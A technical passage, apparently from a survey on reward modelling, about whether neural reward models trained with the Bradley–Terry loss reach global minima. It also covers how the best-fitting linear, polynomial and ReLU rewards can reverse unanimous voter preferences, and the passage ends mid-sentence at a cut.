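Patil and Mintz (2022), in *A Mixed-Integer Programming Approach to Training Dense Neural Networks*, give a formulation for ReLU networks that allows a log-likelihood loss, the family that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. They report that the trained networks were smaller than those of existing methods and competitive on new data. The solver can handle only a limited amount of data at once, so Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith (2020), in *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming*, train in batches. This lets them use more data, but a proof of optimality for one batch applies only to the loss on that batch. They also restrict the weights to integers, and they test on only two small real-world datasets.

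### Random restarts give no lower bound

The usual remedy for local minima is to train from many random starting weights and keep the best result. The lowest loss found is an upper bound on the global minimum, and more runs can lower it but can't prove that it is the minimum. If 1% of starting points lead to the global minimum, 100 independent starts have a 37% chance of all missing it. A thousand would almost certainly find it, but the developer doesn't know whether the share is 1% or one in a billion. A hundred runs that end at the same loss are equally compatible with a global minimum and with a spurious local minimum that attracts nearly every start.

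*Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) describes restarts as one of several "challenges" to a trained network. Another is refitting one layer exactly while the rest stays fixed. If any challenge produces a network of the same class with a lower loss, the original was not optimal, and its loss can be reduced by at least the difference. If every challenge fails, proving that the network is at a global minimum still requires an argument that the challenges cover every way it could improve. The paper constructs a ReLU example in which training reaches exactly optimal output weights for the current hidden layer infinitely many times, yet converges to a point that isn't a global minimum.

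For squared error, they do supply such an argument. They measure how much of the remaining error the challenges could have removed and use this to calculate an upper limit on the distance to the global minimum. They tested this on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with a task whose optimum they already knew. Eight challenges were enough, and the calculated limits were 1.74 to 3.02 times the true gap. The calculation relies on properties of squared error, so it doesn't apply directly to the Bradley–Terry loss.

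For the Bradley–Terry loss, the entropy floor is a lower bound that takes little compute to calculate at any network width. If each reply appears in only one comparison, this bound is zero, so the gap to the global minimum is at most the training loss. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly is therefore certifiably close to a global minimum. The bound is almost uninformative for a small network with an average loss of 0.5 per comparison, since giving every reply the same reward already achieves 0.693.

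## Proofs about local minima and what gradient descent reaches

Gradient descent may reach a global minimum without providing proof that the minimum is global. The likelihood of reaching one depends on which spurious local minima the loss has and how often training converges to them. Most theorems on this concern networks that fit one target or label per data point. A Bradley–Terry term depends on two outputs, so each proof needs checking before it is applied to comparisons.

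### One unit can have exponentially many minima

In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996) studied a single neuron that passes a weighted sum of its inputs through the logistic function. A linear reward predicts vote shares in the same way, with the difference between two options' features as the input. Fitting these predictions to the actual shares by squared error can produce $\lfloor n/d\rfloor^d$ local minima for $n$ comparisons over $d$ features, or 25 for ten comparisons with two features.

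The cause is that squared error becomes flat where the predicted share is close to 0 or 1. In one of their examples, two comparisons have a single feature, with differences of 10 and 0.7 and vote shares of 55% and 25%. The total squared error has one minimum at a weight of 0.013, where it is 0.06. At weights below about $-0.6$, the prediction for the first comparison is almost zero and hardly changes, so the second comparison produces another minimum at $-1.57$, where the total error is 0.30.

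The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing where squared error flattens. As Auer and colleagues note, this kind of loss is convex for a logistic unit, so on these two comparisons it has only one minimum, also at about 0.013. Their theorem therefore doesn't apply to the usual fit of a linear reward.

Their way of combining minima does work for the Bradley–Terry loss if the reward is a ReLU unit. Suppose each of $d$ features has its own copy of the earlier three-option example, with one option at $+1$ on that feature, one at $-1$, and both compared with the same zero option. The first option has reward $\max(0,w_j)$ and the second has reward $\max(0,-w_j)$, so the loss is a sum of $d$ separate one-weight problems. Each problem has a good minimum at 2.197 and a spurious one at $-0.847$, so the full loss has $2^d$ local minima, only one of which is global. With ten features, descent from random signs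 finds the global minimum in one of 1,024 runs on average. The number of minima is still a poor measure of difficulty, because fitting one feature at a time solves the problem immediately.

### Minima that copy the best linear reward

A network with offsets can also get stuck at a linear function. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved this in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* for squared error and one hidden layer of at least two ReLU units. If the data points are distinct and no linear function fits them exactly, the network has a spurious local minimum with the same loss as the best linear fit. Rescaling the weights gives infinitely many such minima.

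The construction starts from the best linear function. One unit computes it, with an offset large enough to keep the unit on at every data point, and the output constant subtracts that offset. The other units are also on at every data point but have output weight zero. All the units stay on after any small change to the weights, so the network is still linear on the data and can't beat the best linear fit. Yun and colleagues then show that the minimum is spurious by constructing a better network whose units are on for only some of the points.

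The first half of this proof works for the Bradley–Terry loss whenever the linear fit has a finite minimum. A short argument replaces the second half. Let $g_j$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the reward of option $j$ at the best linear reward. Adding a second unit with a small output weight $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by approximately

$$\varepsilon\sum_j g_j\max(0,\;u\cdot x_j-b).$$

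We choose $u$ so that all the values $u\cdot x_j$ differ. If the sum were zero for every $b$, lowering $b$ past these values one at a time, starting with the largest, would show that each $g_j$ is zero, so the linear reward would already be the best unrestricted reward. If it is not, some $b$ makes the sum nonzero, and an $\varepsilon$ of the right sign lowers the loss.

A small MLP has a spurious local minimum at the best linear reward for almost any preference data where that reward exists and the MLP can reach a lower loss. On the three options, the unit $\max(0,\,0.405x+1)$ gives rewards of 0.595, 1 and 1.405. The gaps between these rewards are the same as for the best linear reward, and training can stop there at a loss of 1.346.

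In *Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks*, He, Wang and Tao (2020) extend the theorem to networks of any depth and to a broad class of differentiable losses, including cross-entropy. These losses are still defined on individually labelled points, so the pairwise case needs the argument above.

They also prove that, with one hidden layer and a convex loss, every local minimum inside an activation pattern has the lowest loss possible for that pattern. The proof, like the enumeration algorithm, relies on the loss being convex within each pattern, which is also true of the Bradley–Terry loss. A run that stops at a spurious minimum of this kind has therefore found the best weights for its pattern, but another pattern allows a lower loss.

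### Classification losses

Preference fitting resembles binary classification more than regression, since each vote only records which option won. In *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), the question is whether a network at a local minimum can still misclassify training examples. They prove that it can't, under several conditions:

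- The loss is a smooth version of the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once an example is on the correct side by a sufficient margin.
- The units are smooth, such as the softplus $\log(1+e^t)$, a rounded version of the ReLU.
- The network has one hidden layer, or a one-layer network runs in parallel with a deeper one and their outputs are added.
- Either a linear function separates the two classes, or the classes lie in different subspaces.

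If the data are linearly separable, the theorem requires only a single unit with a positive slope everywhere. If the classes lie in different subspaces, it may require about as many units as examples, or far fewer if the subspaces differ in many dimensions.

Comparisons generally violate these conditions. The quantity to classify is the difference between a network's outputs at two options. This difference subtracts as many units as it adds, so it isn't the kind of network the theorem covers. Zero error is also impossible when judges disagree about the same pair, and the Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero.

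Liang and colleagues show different results for the logistic loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss for a single labelled example. When the units are smooth and the classes lie in different subspaces, every stationary point is a saddle, so there are no local minima. They also prove that, for any feedforward network, every stationary point misclassifies at least one example if both classes are present.

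A neural reward model that ranks every training comparison correctly has not reached a stationary point, because scaling up its output weights would still lower its loss, as with complete separation in logistic regression.

The positive theorem does not hold for ReLU units. Liang and colleagues show that, for any dataset, a ReLU network has a local minimum whose error rate is at least the share of the smaller class. Such a minimum can occur when the offsets are so negative that every unit is off for every example. The output is then constant, and small changes to the weights don't switch any unit on. Adding units doesn't remove this minimum, since they can all be off too.

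For a reward model, the corresponding minimum gives every option the same reward and has a loss of 0.693 per comparison. Training two units with offsets on the three options can therefore stop at any of five losses: 0.936 if one unit responds only to $+1$ and the other only to $-1$, 1.018 if both respond only to $+1$, 1.304 if both respond only to $-1$, 1.346 if both are always on, and 1.386 if both are always off.

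### How often descent gets stuck

Even if a bad minimum exists, training may not end there. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, tested whether it does in a setting that looks favourable. The network is a sum of ReLU units with output weights fixed at 1 and no offsets. Its targets come from another network of the same form, whose $k$ units have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. The inputs are Gaussian and the loss is the expected squared error, so the global minimum is zero.

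They couldn't solve for the stationary points with a formula, so they used gradient descent to find candidates and a computer to verify them:

1. Run gradient descent until the gradient for each unit has length at most $10^{-9}$, and keep the result if the loss is clearly above zero.
2. Calculate, with guaranteed precision, a positive lower bound on the curvature in every direction, and an upper bound on how quickly the curvature can change.
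3. Use these bounds to draw a small sphere around the point on which the loss is everywhere higher than at the centre. The loss must then have a local minimum inside the sphere.
4. Check that the loss can't fall to zero within such a short distance.

In every verified case, a true local minimum lay within $2\times10^{-6}$ of the point where descent had stopped. With 1,000 runs for each combination of sizes, the share that ended near a spurious minimum was as follows:

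| Units in the target network | Same number trained | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |
| 20 | 94% | not tested | not tested |

At the spurious minimum for six units, five units each nearly match one target unit. The sixth points away from its own target, and the other five each supply part of what is missing. The loss at these minima is fairly low, averaging 0.033 for 20 units, which is about 1% of the loss from the best constant output.

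The proof doesn't transfer to comparisons, because it depends on exact formulas for squared error with Gaussian inputs. But if the rewards are small and the voters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the excess comparison loss over random pairs is nearly proportional to the variance of the network's error. Squared error also penalises the average error, which has no effect on comparisons. None of these works shows whether the same traps remain under the comparison loss.

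### More units in the three-option example

For the three options at $-1$, $0$ and $+1$, one can calculate the chance of getting stuck exactly. Take $m$ units with output weights fixed at 1 and no offsets:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m\max(0,\,w_ix).$$

The reward $p$ of option $+1$ is the sum of the positive weights, and the reward $q$ of option $-1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights. The loss has slope $\frac{1}{1+e^{-p}}-0.9$ in $p$ and $\frac{1}{1+e^{-q}}-0.7$ in $q$. From small starting weights, both slopes are negative, so gradient descent with small steps increases the absolute value of every weight and never changes its sign. If there is at least one weight of each sign, $p$ reaches 2.197, $q$ reaches 0.847, and the loss reaches the entropy floor of 0.936.

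Descent fails only if all the starting signs agree. When each sign is equally likely and independent of the others, this has probability

$$2\cdot 2^{-m}=2^{1-m},$$

which is one half for two units and about 0.002 for ten. Half of the failures end at 1.018 and the other half at 1.304. Spurious minima exist at every width, but descent meets them less often as the width grows.

With two or more units, these minima are flat in some directions. If two positive weights sum to 2.197, moving weight from one unit to the other leaves the loss unchanged until one weight reaches zero. Pushing that weight below zero then lowers the loss towards 0.936, so there is a path to the global minimum that never goes uphill. Gradient descent doesn't follow it because the slope along the flat part is zero. Yun and colleagues cite a theorem by Venturi and others that rules out closed valleys, which have no such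 path out, for networks with at least as many hidden units as data points. Their own spurious minima are compatible with the theorem because they are also flat.

Training the output weights as well makes failure more likely. Suppose all the weights start small and come from the same symmetric distribution. If a unit's output weight is negative and larger in magnitude than its input weight, raising the rewards shrinks the input weight to zero, where it stays. Each unit has a 1/4 chance of this. The remaining units are equally likely to fit either side, so the chance of not reaching the floor with $m$ units is $2(5/8)^m-(1/4)^m$, which is 72% for two units and 1.8% for ten.

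In this example, extra width makes failure rarer. Safran and Shamir found that failure became more common as networks grew, but their target network grew too, leaving no spare units. Here, two units are enough for the three options, so every further unit is spare.

The number of features also affects how many spare units are needed. In the version with a separate copy of the three options on each of $d$ features, $m$ units with output weight 1 reach the global minimum with probability $(1-2^{1-m})^d$. With 4,096 features and ten units, descent misses the best fit on eight features on average, and the chance of missing none is about 0.03%. Twenty units raise that chance to 99.2%. However, missing eight features adds only about 0.05% to the total loss, so descent can come very close to the global minimum even when it almost never reaches it.

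### What the standard guarantees promise

General theorems about gradient descent on non-convex losses don't promise a global minimum. Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$. A step of size $1/L$ then lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by $2L$. Since the loss can fall by at most some amount $\Delta$ in total, at least one of the first $T$ steps must start at a point where the gradient has length at most

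$$\sqrt{2L\Delta/T}.$$

This guarantees only a nearly stationary point, which could be the spurious minimum at $-0.847$. Proving even this is harder for ReLU networks, because the gradient jumps when a unit switches on.

Learning from comparisons without a reward model leads to the same kind of guarantee. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2026) train a policy, the rule a system such as a simulated robot uses to choose its actions. At each update, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters in a random direction and runs both the original and the changed policy. Judges compare $N$ pairs of batches, with $D$ runs in each batch. If the changed policy wins the majority vote, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction, and otherwise in the opposite one. The method assumes that a higher reward makes a win more likely, but it doesn't require knowing how the size of a reward gap affects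 the votes.

If the policy has $d$ parameters and each run lasts $H$ steps, they prove that after $T$ updates the expected length of the gradient of the policy's average reward is at most of order

$$\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{\frac HT}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right),$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $\sigma'(0)$ measures how sensitive the votes are to small reward gaps and equals 1/4 in the Bradley–Terry model. The term $\varepsilon_D$ is the difference in average reward below which the judges may not identify the better policy, and it is at most of order $H/\sqrt D$. Halving this bound takes four times as many updates, 16 times as many pairs of batches, and 16 times as many runs in each batch.

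The theorem assumes that the average reward is a smooth function of the parameters, but not that it is concave, so even with unlimited data it guarantees only a policy at a stationary point of that reward. Skipping the reward model avoids spurious minima in the reward fit, but optimising the policy is also a non-convex problem.

### The cost of finding a stationary point

Finding a stationary point can itself take a lot of computation. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues, 2020) determines exactly how hard it is to find a point where gradient descent stops in a bounded region with flat sides. At the boundary, such a point may have a nonzero gradient if every downhill direction leads out of the region.

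The gradient descent problem always has a solution, so its hardness is measured using classes of search problems that are guaranteed to have one, rather than by NP-hardness. PLS contains those solvable by making local improvements until none is left. PPAD contains those whose solution exists because a path in a directed graph that has a beginning must also have an end. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game is a well-known example. Fearnley and colleagues prove that the gradient descent problem is as hard as any problem that belongs to both classes. Researchers believe that the hardest of these problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, partly because of cryptographic assumptions.

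This doesn't conflict with the bound $\sqrt{2L\Delta/T}$. If $L$ and $\Delta$ are moderate, gradient descent reaches a gradient of length 0.001 in a reasonable number of steps, but each further decimal digit of precision multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 100. The problem becomes hard when the number of digits can grow with the input, or when $L$ can be enormous.

The theorem covers differentiable functions in general, but a reward model's loss has more structure. For a small MLP, finding a stationary point of the Bradley–Terry loss is easy. One can switch off all the units, or fit a linear reward by convex optimisation and copy it into the network using the construction of Yun and colleagues. Both methods give local minima to any desired accuracy, but neither uses the network's ability to represent nonlinear rewards. The difficult part of the fit is finding a good stationary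 point.

### Very wide networks

With enough units, gradient descent can provably succeed. One line of proof uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In a very wide network with suitable scaling, each weight needs to change only slightly during training, so the output is approximately

$$h(x;\theta)\approx h(x;\theta_0)+\langle g(x;\theta_0),\,\theta-\theta_0\rangle,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The gradient at the start thus acts as a frozen embedding. The reward is linear in the weights, and the Bradley–Terry loss is approximately convex. The kernel is the matrix of inner products between the options' gradients. If its smallest eigenvalue is positive, the gradients are linearly independent and the linearised network can produce any rewards on the data.

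The $m$-unit example shows this on a small scale. The gradient for option $+1$ has an entry of 1 for each positive weight and 0 for the others. The gradient for option $-1$ has an entry of $-1$ for each negative weight and 0 for the others. The two gradients are perpendicular, and the kernel's eigenvalues are the numbers of positive and negative weights. The smaller eigenvalue is zero exactly when all the signs agree, which is when descent fails. Because the signs never change during training, the linear approximation is exact here even for small $m$.

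Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, apply the NTK approach to pairwise comparisons. A dueling bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses two options, learns which one a judge prefers, and uses the answers to look for the best option. Theirs fits a ReLU network with the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, which keeps the weights close to their starting values. For a sufficiently wide network, they prove that the learned reward gap between any two available options differs from the true gap by at most

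$$\nu_T\,\sigma_{t-1}(x,x')+2\varepsilon_{m,t}.$$

The first term measures how much uncertainty the comparisons so far leave about the pair. The second is the error from treating the network as linear. For $t$ comparisons and a network of depth $L$ and width $m$, it is

$$\varepsilon_{m,t}=C\,m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log m}\;L^3\left(\frac t\lambda\right)^{4/3}.$$

The width $m$ has to be at least a polynomial in the number of rounds $T$, the number of options per round, the depth, $1/\lambda_0$ (where $\lambda_0$ is the kernel's smallest eigenvalue) and several other quantities. Verma and colleagues want the linearisation error to be of order $1/T$. With $\lambda$ and the depth fixed, this requires $m^{1/6}$ to grow at least as fast as $T^{7/3}$, so $m$ must grow at least as fast as $T^{14}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 comparisons would need a width of $10^{42}$ units. Just keeping the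 error constant would need a width of $T^8$, or $10^{24}$ units for the same 1,000 comparisons. These widths are sufficient for the proof, and much smaller networks may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

The data assumptions are also restrictive. The votes must follow the Bradley–Terry model, or a similar one, with a single true reward function whose values lie between $-1$ and $1$. Groups of voters with different values would violate the single-reward assumption. A positive $\lambda_0$ also rules out identical options, because their gradients would be equal and make the kernel singular. The requirement that each feature appear twice is harmless, since one can copy the features. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to votes that arrive late, and its neural version keeps the standard NTK assumptions.

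Mean-field analyses, such as Chizat and Bach's, let the units move far from their starting values. They replace the list of units with a distribution $\rho$ over possible units:

$$f(x)=\int\alpha\max(0,\,u\cdot x)\,d\rho(\alpha,u).$$

The reward is linear in $\rho$, so the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in $\rho$, but not in the weights of any finite network. If the starting distribution contains units pointing in every direction, any unit that could lower the loss is already present and starts to grow. Training can then converge only where no new unit would lower the loss, which is the test for a global minimum in the convex program of Pilanci and Ergen. The basic result is for infinitely many units and assumes that training converges, so it doesn't establish how wide a real network must be.

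## What can be proved about the best reward without computing it

We can prove how the best reward must rank certain options, or how far from the truth it can be, without finding it. Such a proof can start from the fact that no other reward in the class has a lower loss. The results apply to every global minimum, however hard it is to reach, but not to a network that training leaves at a spurious local minimum.

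### A reward that reverses a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues proved that the best linear reward can violate Pareto optimality, meaning that it can rank one option above another even though every voter prefers the second. An example with three voters and four options, each option having two features, is enough to show this. Two of the voters want as much as possible of the first feature, the third wants as much as possible of the second, and each voter compares all six pairs of options.

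| Option | First feature | Second feature | Best linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0026 |
| C | 3 | −4 | 0.550 |
| D | 4 | −6 | 0.859 |

The best linear reward is $-0.070x-0.190y$. B has more of both features than A, so all three voters prefer it, but it gets the lower reward. The difference in reward is tiny because A and B are almost identical, but the same weights also apply to options that nobody has compared. Every voter would prefer a new option at $(5,5)$ to A, but the reward predicts that it would get only 21% of the votes against A.

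Both weights are negative, although no voter wants less of either feature, because votes record which option won but not by how much. Every pair except A and B splits two to one, whether the options are close together or far apart. If B were where A is, the loss would be lowest with a reward gap of 0.52 between A and C and 0.36 between C and D, a ratio of about 1.4. But a linear reward's gaps depend on distance. Going from A to C adds 3 to the first feature and takes 4 from the second, while going from C to D adds 1 and takes 2. If the first weight were zero or positive and the reward still rose from C to D, the first gap would be at least twice the second. The fitted first weight is negative because that brings the ratio closer to 1.4.

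If each option could have any reward, the reversal would disappear, because the fit would then rank options by their wins, and B has more wins than A. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that linear rewards can also take any values on three options that don't lie on a line, so for such options a reversal requires a fourth.

The original proof uses six options: $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and a near copy of each. A majority ranks the first three in this order, and the minority ranks them in reverse. The reward weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on these three options are a positive multiple of $(1,0)$. If the copy of $(0,0)$ is shifted slightly left and twice as far up, both groups prefer it to $(0,0)$, but its reward is lower. The printed coordinates instead shift the copy further left than up, so a majority with the stated weights $(1,1)$ would prefer $(0,0)$. Giving the majority a larger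 weight on the second feature repairs the proof without changing any ranking. The theorem covers all strictly convex losses, and all convex losses that never fall as the rejected option's reward rises relative to the chosen one's. The only condition is that equal rewards must not minimise the loss on a comparison.

The same construction violates a second axiom, majority consistency. This axiom requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward class can produce that ranking, then the fitted reward produces it. In the table, the ranking D, C, B, A agrees with the majority on every pair, and the linear reward $x$ produces it, but the best fit ranks A above B.

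Other objectives don't necessarily guarantee Pareto optimality either. Ge and colleagues show that the linear ranking with the fewest disagreements can violate it, so even an exact solution to that NP-hard problem may not be Pareto optimal. They also consider a loss that counts only the majority's side of each pair. Minimising it guarantees majority consistency, but no rule that uses only majority preferences can guarantee Pareto optimality over linear rewards.

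Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the reversal to a limit on the length of the reward's weight vector. For example, a single voter with weights $(0.5,1)$ prefers the third of the options $(1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(-0.1,0.1)$ to the second. If the reward's vector must have length 1, the best choice is about $(0.998,0.055)$, which ranks the second above the third. The first option is far from the other two, so the best choice uses most of the available length to rank it correctly. Weight decay of a suitable strength would have the same effect. When voters disagree, the disputed pairs limit the weights without any explicit constraint.

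### Polynomials fail in the same way

A linear reward rises in only one direction, but more flexible rewards can also fail to respect unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that polynomials of any fixed degree $k$ can violate both Pareto optimality and majority consistency. Their proof again uses two features and three voters who each care about one feature. The four options in the table follow their construction for degree one, with rounder coordinates.

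The proof starts with a degenerate dataset in which A and B are both at the origin. If the options can have any rewards, as long as A and B have the same one, the loss has exactly one minimum, because it is strictly convex and the voters' disagreements keep the other rewards finite. Hollender and Kraiczy place the remaining options on $k$ parallel lines, $y=-2x+1$ to $y=-2x+k$, with $k+1$ options on each, so that the function $-x-y$ gives each option its reward at this minimum.

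No other polynomial of degree at most $k$ with the same value at the origin is optimal. Suppose one were, and subtract it from $-x-y$. The difference is zero at every option, so it has $k+1$ zeros on each line. A polynomial of degree at most $k$ with more than $k$ zeros on a line is zero along the whole line, so the linear expression that defines the line is one of its factors. The product of these $k$ factors already has degree $k$, so the difference is a constant times that product. The constant is zero because the difference is zero at the origin and none of the lines passes through the origin.

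Now B moves to $(\delta,\delta)$ for some small positive $\delta$, which gives it more of both features than A. Berge's maximum theorem implies that if the loss changes continuously and the parameters stay in a closed and bounded set, then for small changes every new minimiser is close to an old one. The only old minimiser is $-x-y$, so every new one also gives B a lower reward than A. The bounded set here contains the coefficients between $-2$ and $2$, and the earlier convexity argument covers all the others.

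For degree two, this takes eight options: the pair A and B, and three on each of two lines. A quadratic has five coefficients that affect comparisons, and the six options on the lines are enough to determine them.

### The same theorem for small networks

The conference abstract by Hollender and Kraiczy mentions only polynomials, but a later version of the paper extends the failure of Pareto optimality to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, for every fixed width $k\ge 2$. Like the polynomial proof, the network proof starts with a degenerate dataset in which two options are at the same point, then separates them. However, the polynomial proof also relied on a unique optimum and on convexity, and networks have neither.

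At width two, the intended reward is

$$z(x,y)=\max(0,-S)+(M-1)\max(0,\,s_2-S),\qquad S=x+y,$$

where $M>1$ and $s_2<0$. As $S$ falls below zero, the reward first rises with slope 1 and then, beyond a crease at $S=s_2$, with slope $M$. One option is at the origin, followed by the pair that will later separate, then 12 options before the second crease and 12 after it. That makes 27 options, placed so that $z$ gives each its best unrestricted reward.

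All optimal networks therefore agree at the options, up to a constant, but they can differ elsewhere. For example, replacing $\max(0,-S)$ with $\max(0,1-S)-1$ changes the reward only where $S$ is positive, and there are no options there. So agreement at the options is not enough for the proof, which must also show that all optimal networks slope the same way around the pair.

It does this in three steps:

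1. *Count regions.* A network with two units has at most two creases, and two lines divide the plane into at most four regions. Of the 12 options in each group, at least three must therefore share a region. The network is linear there, apart from a constant, and no three options lie on a line, so those three determine its slope. Somewhere among the first group, every optimal network has gradient $-(1,1)$, and somewhere among the second, $-M(1,1)$.
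2. *Make the creases parallel.* A unit that is on contributes a fixed vector to the gradient, so each of these two gradients is the sum of one or both units' vectors. In every possible case, both vectors turn out to be multiples of $(1,1)$. All creases are therefore parallel to the line $x+y=0$, and the reward depends only on $S$.
3. *Rule out a crease at the pair.* One crease has to lie between the places where the two slopes occur. That leaves at most one for the stretch from the first group to the origin, which contains the pair. The reward follows the line $-S$ at the start of this stretch and has to be back on it at the origin. With only one bend it could not return, so it never leaves the line.

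At larger widths, the second step requires choosing $M$ carefully. With three units, the slopes are 1, $M$ and $M^2$. If $M$ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, then $1+M=M^2$, so two units could produce all three slopes and the third unit could bend the reward somewhere else. Hollender and Kraiczy show that only finitely many values of $M$ cause such coincidences at any width, and choose one that doesn't.

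Hollender and Kraiczy then move one option of the pair by $\delta(1,2)$. Every voter prefers the moved option to the other, but any reward that falls at the same rate in both features gives it a lower value. The pair lies in a small disc that no crease of any optimal network touches. Networks with slightly different parameters also have no crease in the disc, and they slope there in almost the same direction as the optimal ones. Because there are many optimal networks, the proof applies Berge's theorem to the whole set to show that, for small enough $\delta$, every new optimum is one of these nearby networks. Every new optimum therefore ranks the pair against the voters' unanimous preference.

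Without convexity, the proof still has to require that the parameters lie between $-W$ and $W$ for some finite $W$. The proof works for any $W$ large enough to include $z$, but $\delta$ may have to shrink as $W$ grows. It therefore doesn't provide a single dataset on which networks with unbounded weights must fail.

The number of options grows faster for networks than for polynomials, because more creases can create more regions:

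| Degree or width | Options for polynomials | Options for networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 | 14 | 66 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 112 | 1,683 |

### What the network theorem leaves open

The theorem proves only that for every width there is some dataset on which the best network fails. That dataset's options have specially chosen positions, and the two options that the network ranks in the wrong order are almost identical. For that pair, the network predicts a vote share just below 50% when it should be 100%. But as in the linear example, the network also gives higher reward to less of both features throughout a strip around the pair, so it could rank new options there wrongly by wider margins.

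The theorem also doesn't determine what training returns, since a run that ends at a spurious minimum could rank the pair either way. But it does show that better optimisation alone can't guarantee Pareto optimality, because on these datasets a perfect optimiser would always get the pair wrong. A network with at least as many units as options avoids the problem, because it can produce the best unrestricted rewards, which respect unanimous preferences when all voters compare all pairs.

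Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to networks of any fixed depth and width, and to transformers of fixed architecture, if their parameters are suitably bounded. For networks, they claim only that Pareto optimality fails, but their argument about majority consistency for polynomials seems to apply to networks too. One group of voters again holds a majority, so its ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. A network with one active unit can produce this ranking, but every optimal network reverses one of the ranking's pairs.

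For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy prove a positive result by changing the data instead of the reward class. If comparisons cover all directions in feature space uniformly and the two options are always the same distance apart, the best linear reward is Pareto optimal, even on pairs that nobody has compared. The result requires at least two voters with different directions and holds for a broad class of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry. With such data, a voter's loss depends only on the length of the weight vector and its angle to the voter's own direction. If the reward reversed a unanimous preference, its weight vector could be rotated closer to every voter's direction, which would lower every voter's loss. The guarantee fails for Bradley–Terry if the distance varies with direction along an ellipse. A developer can equalise distances by rescaling each difference vector before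 computing the loss, but making the directions uniform may require reweighting or new data. Majority consistency can fail even under these conditions, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here, because a tiny change in vote shares could force the reward to switch from one group's direction to the other's.

### Error bounds that start from the minimiser

Statistical theories of reward modelling instead assume that all judges share one true reward $r^*$ and that their votes depart from it only by chance. The question is how quickly the best fit approaches $r^*$ as the number of comparisons grows.

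Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, answer it for deep ReLU networks. For the Bradley–Terry model, their estimator is

$$\hat r\in\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal F}\hat L(r),$$

where $\hat L$ is the average Bradley–Terry loss over the $N$ training comparisons and $\mathcal F$ is the class of networks with a given depth and width. In other words, $\hat r$ is a global minimum of the training loss.

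They assume that $r^*$ is a bounded function of $d$ inputs with smoothness $\beta$, roughly the number of derivatives it has. The possible responses form a finite set, and their rewards for each prompt sum to zero, which fixes the free constant. The comparisons must also connect all the responses well enough. If a response appears in only one comparison, its reward may be badly wrong even when the predicted votes are accurate on average. This condition suits a fixed set of responses better than chatbot data, where most replies appear in one comparison.

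If the network grows suitably with $N$, the mean squared error of $\hat r$ is at most of order

$$N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

ignoring logarithms. With ten inputs and $\beta=2$, this is $N^{-1/7}$, so halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons. With 4,096 inputs, it would take $2^{2050}$ times as many. The rate has to hold for every reward of the given smoothness, including those that depend on all the inputs in complicated ways, so a simpler true reward may be much easier to learn.

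Luo and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the true reward lost by always choosing the response that $\hat r$ scores highest. In this bound, the exponent is divided by $3-2\gamma$. The value of $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when judges clearly prefer the best response on most prompts. In the example with ten inputs, 128 times as many comparisons reduce the regret bound by about 21% when $\gamma$ is near 0 and by half when it is near 1.

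These rates omit large constants. For ten inputs, $\beta=2$ and 16,384 comparisons, the theorem's network has width 1,026,000 and depth 48,384. The paper's experiment with the same numbers of inputs and training comparisons used widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13. Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose again for the largest ones. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to random error in the data. Worse optimisation could also have contributed, because the trained networks were not known to be global minima.

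### Where an optimisation error enters

Luo and colleagues leave optimisation outside the scope of their study, but their proof uses it in one step. Let $L$ be the expected loss on new comparisons, and let $\tilde r$ be the network in $\mathcal F$ with the lowest expected loss. The excess loss of $\hat r$ is then a sum of four differences:

$$\begin{aligned}L(\hat r)-L(r^*)={}&[L(\hat r)-\hat L(\hat r)]+[\hat L(\hat r)-\hat L(\tilde r)]\\&+[\hat L(\tilde r)-L(\tilde r)]+[L(\tilde r)-L(r^*)].\end{aligned}$$

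The first and third differences come from the finite sample and shrink as $N$ grows, provided the class doesn't grow too fast. The last is the approximation error, which is smaller for larger networks. The second is the difference in training loss between two networks. If $\hat r$ is a global minimum of the training loss, it is at most zero, so we can drop it.

Suppose instead that training stops at a network whose average loss is $\Delta$ above the global minimum. The second difference is then at most $\Delta$, and the bound becomes

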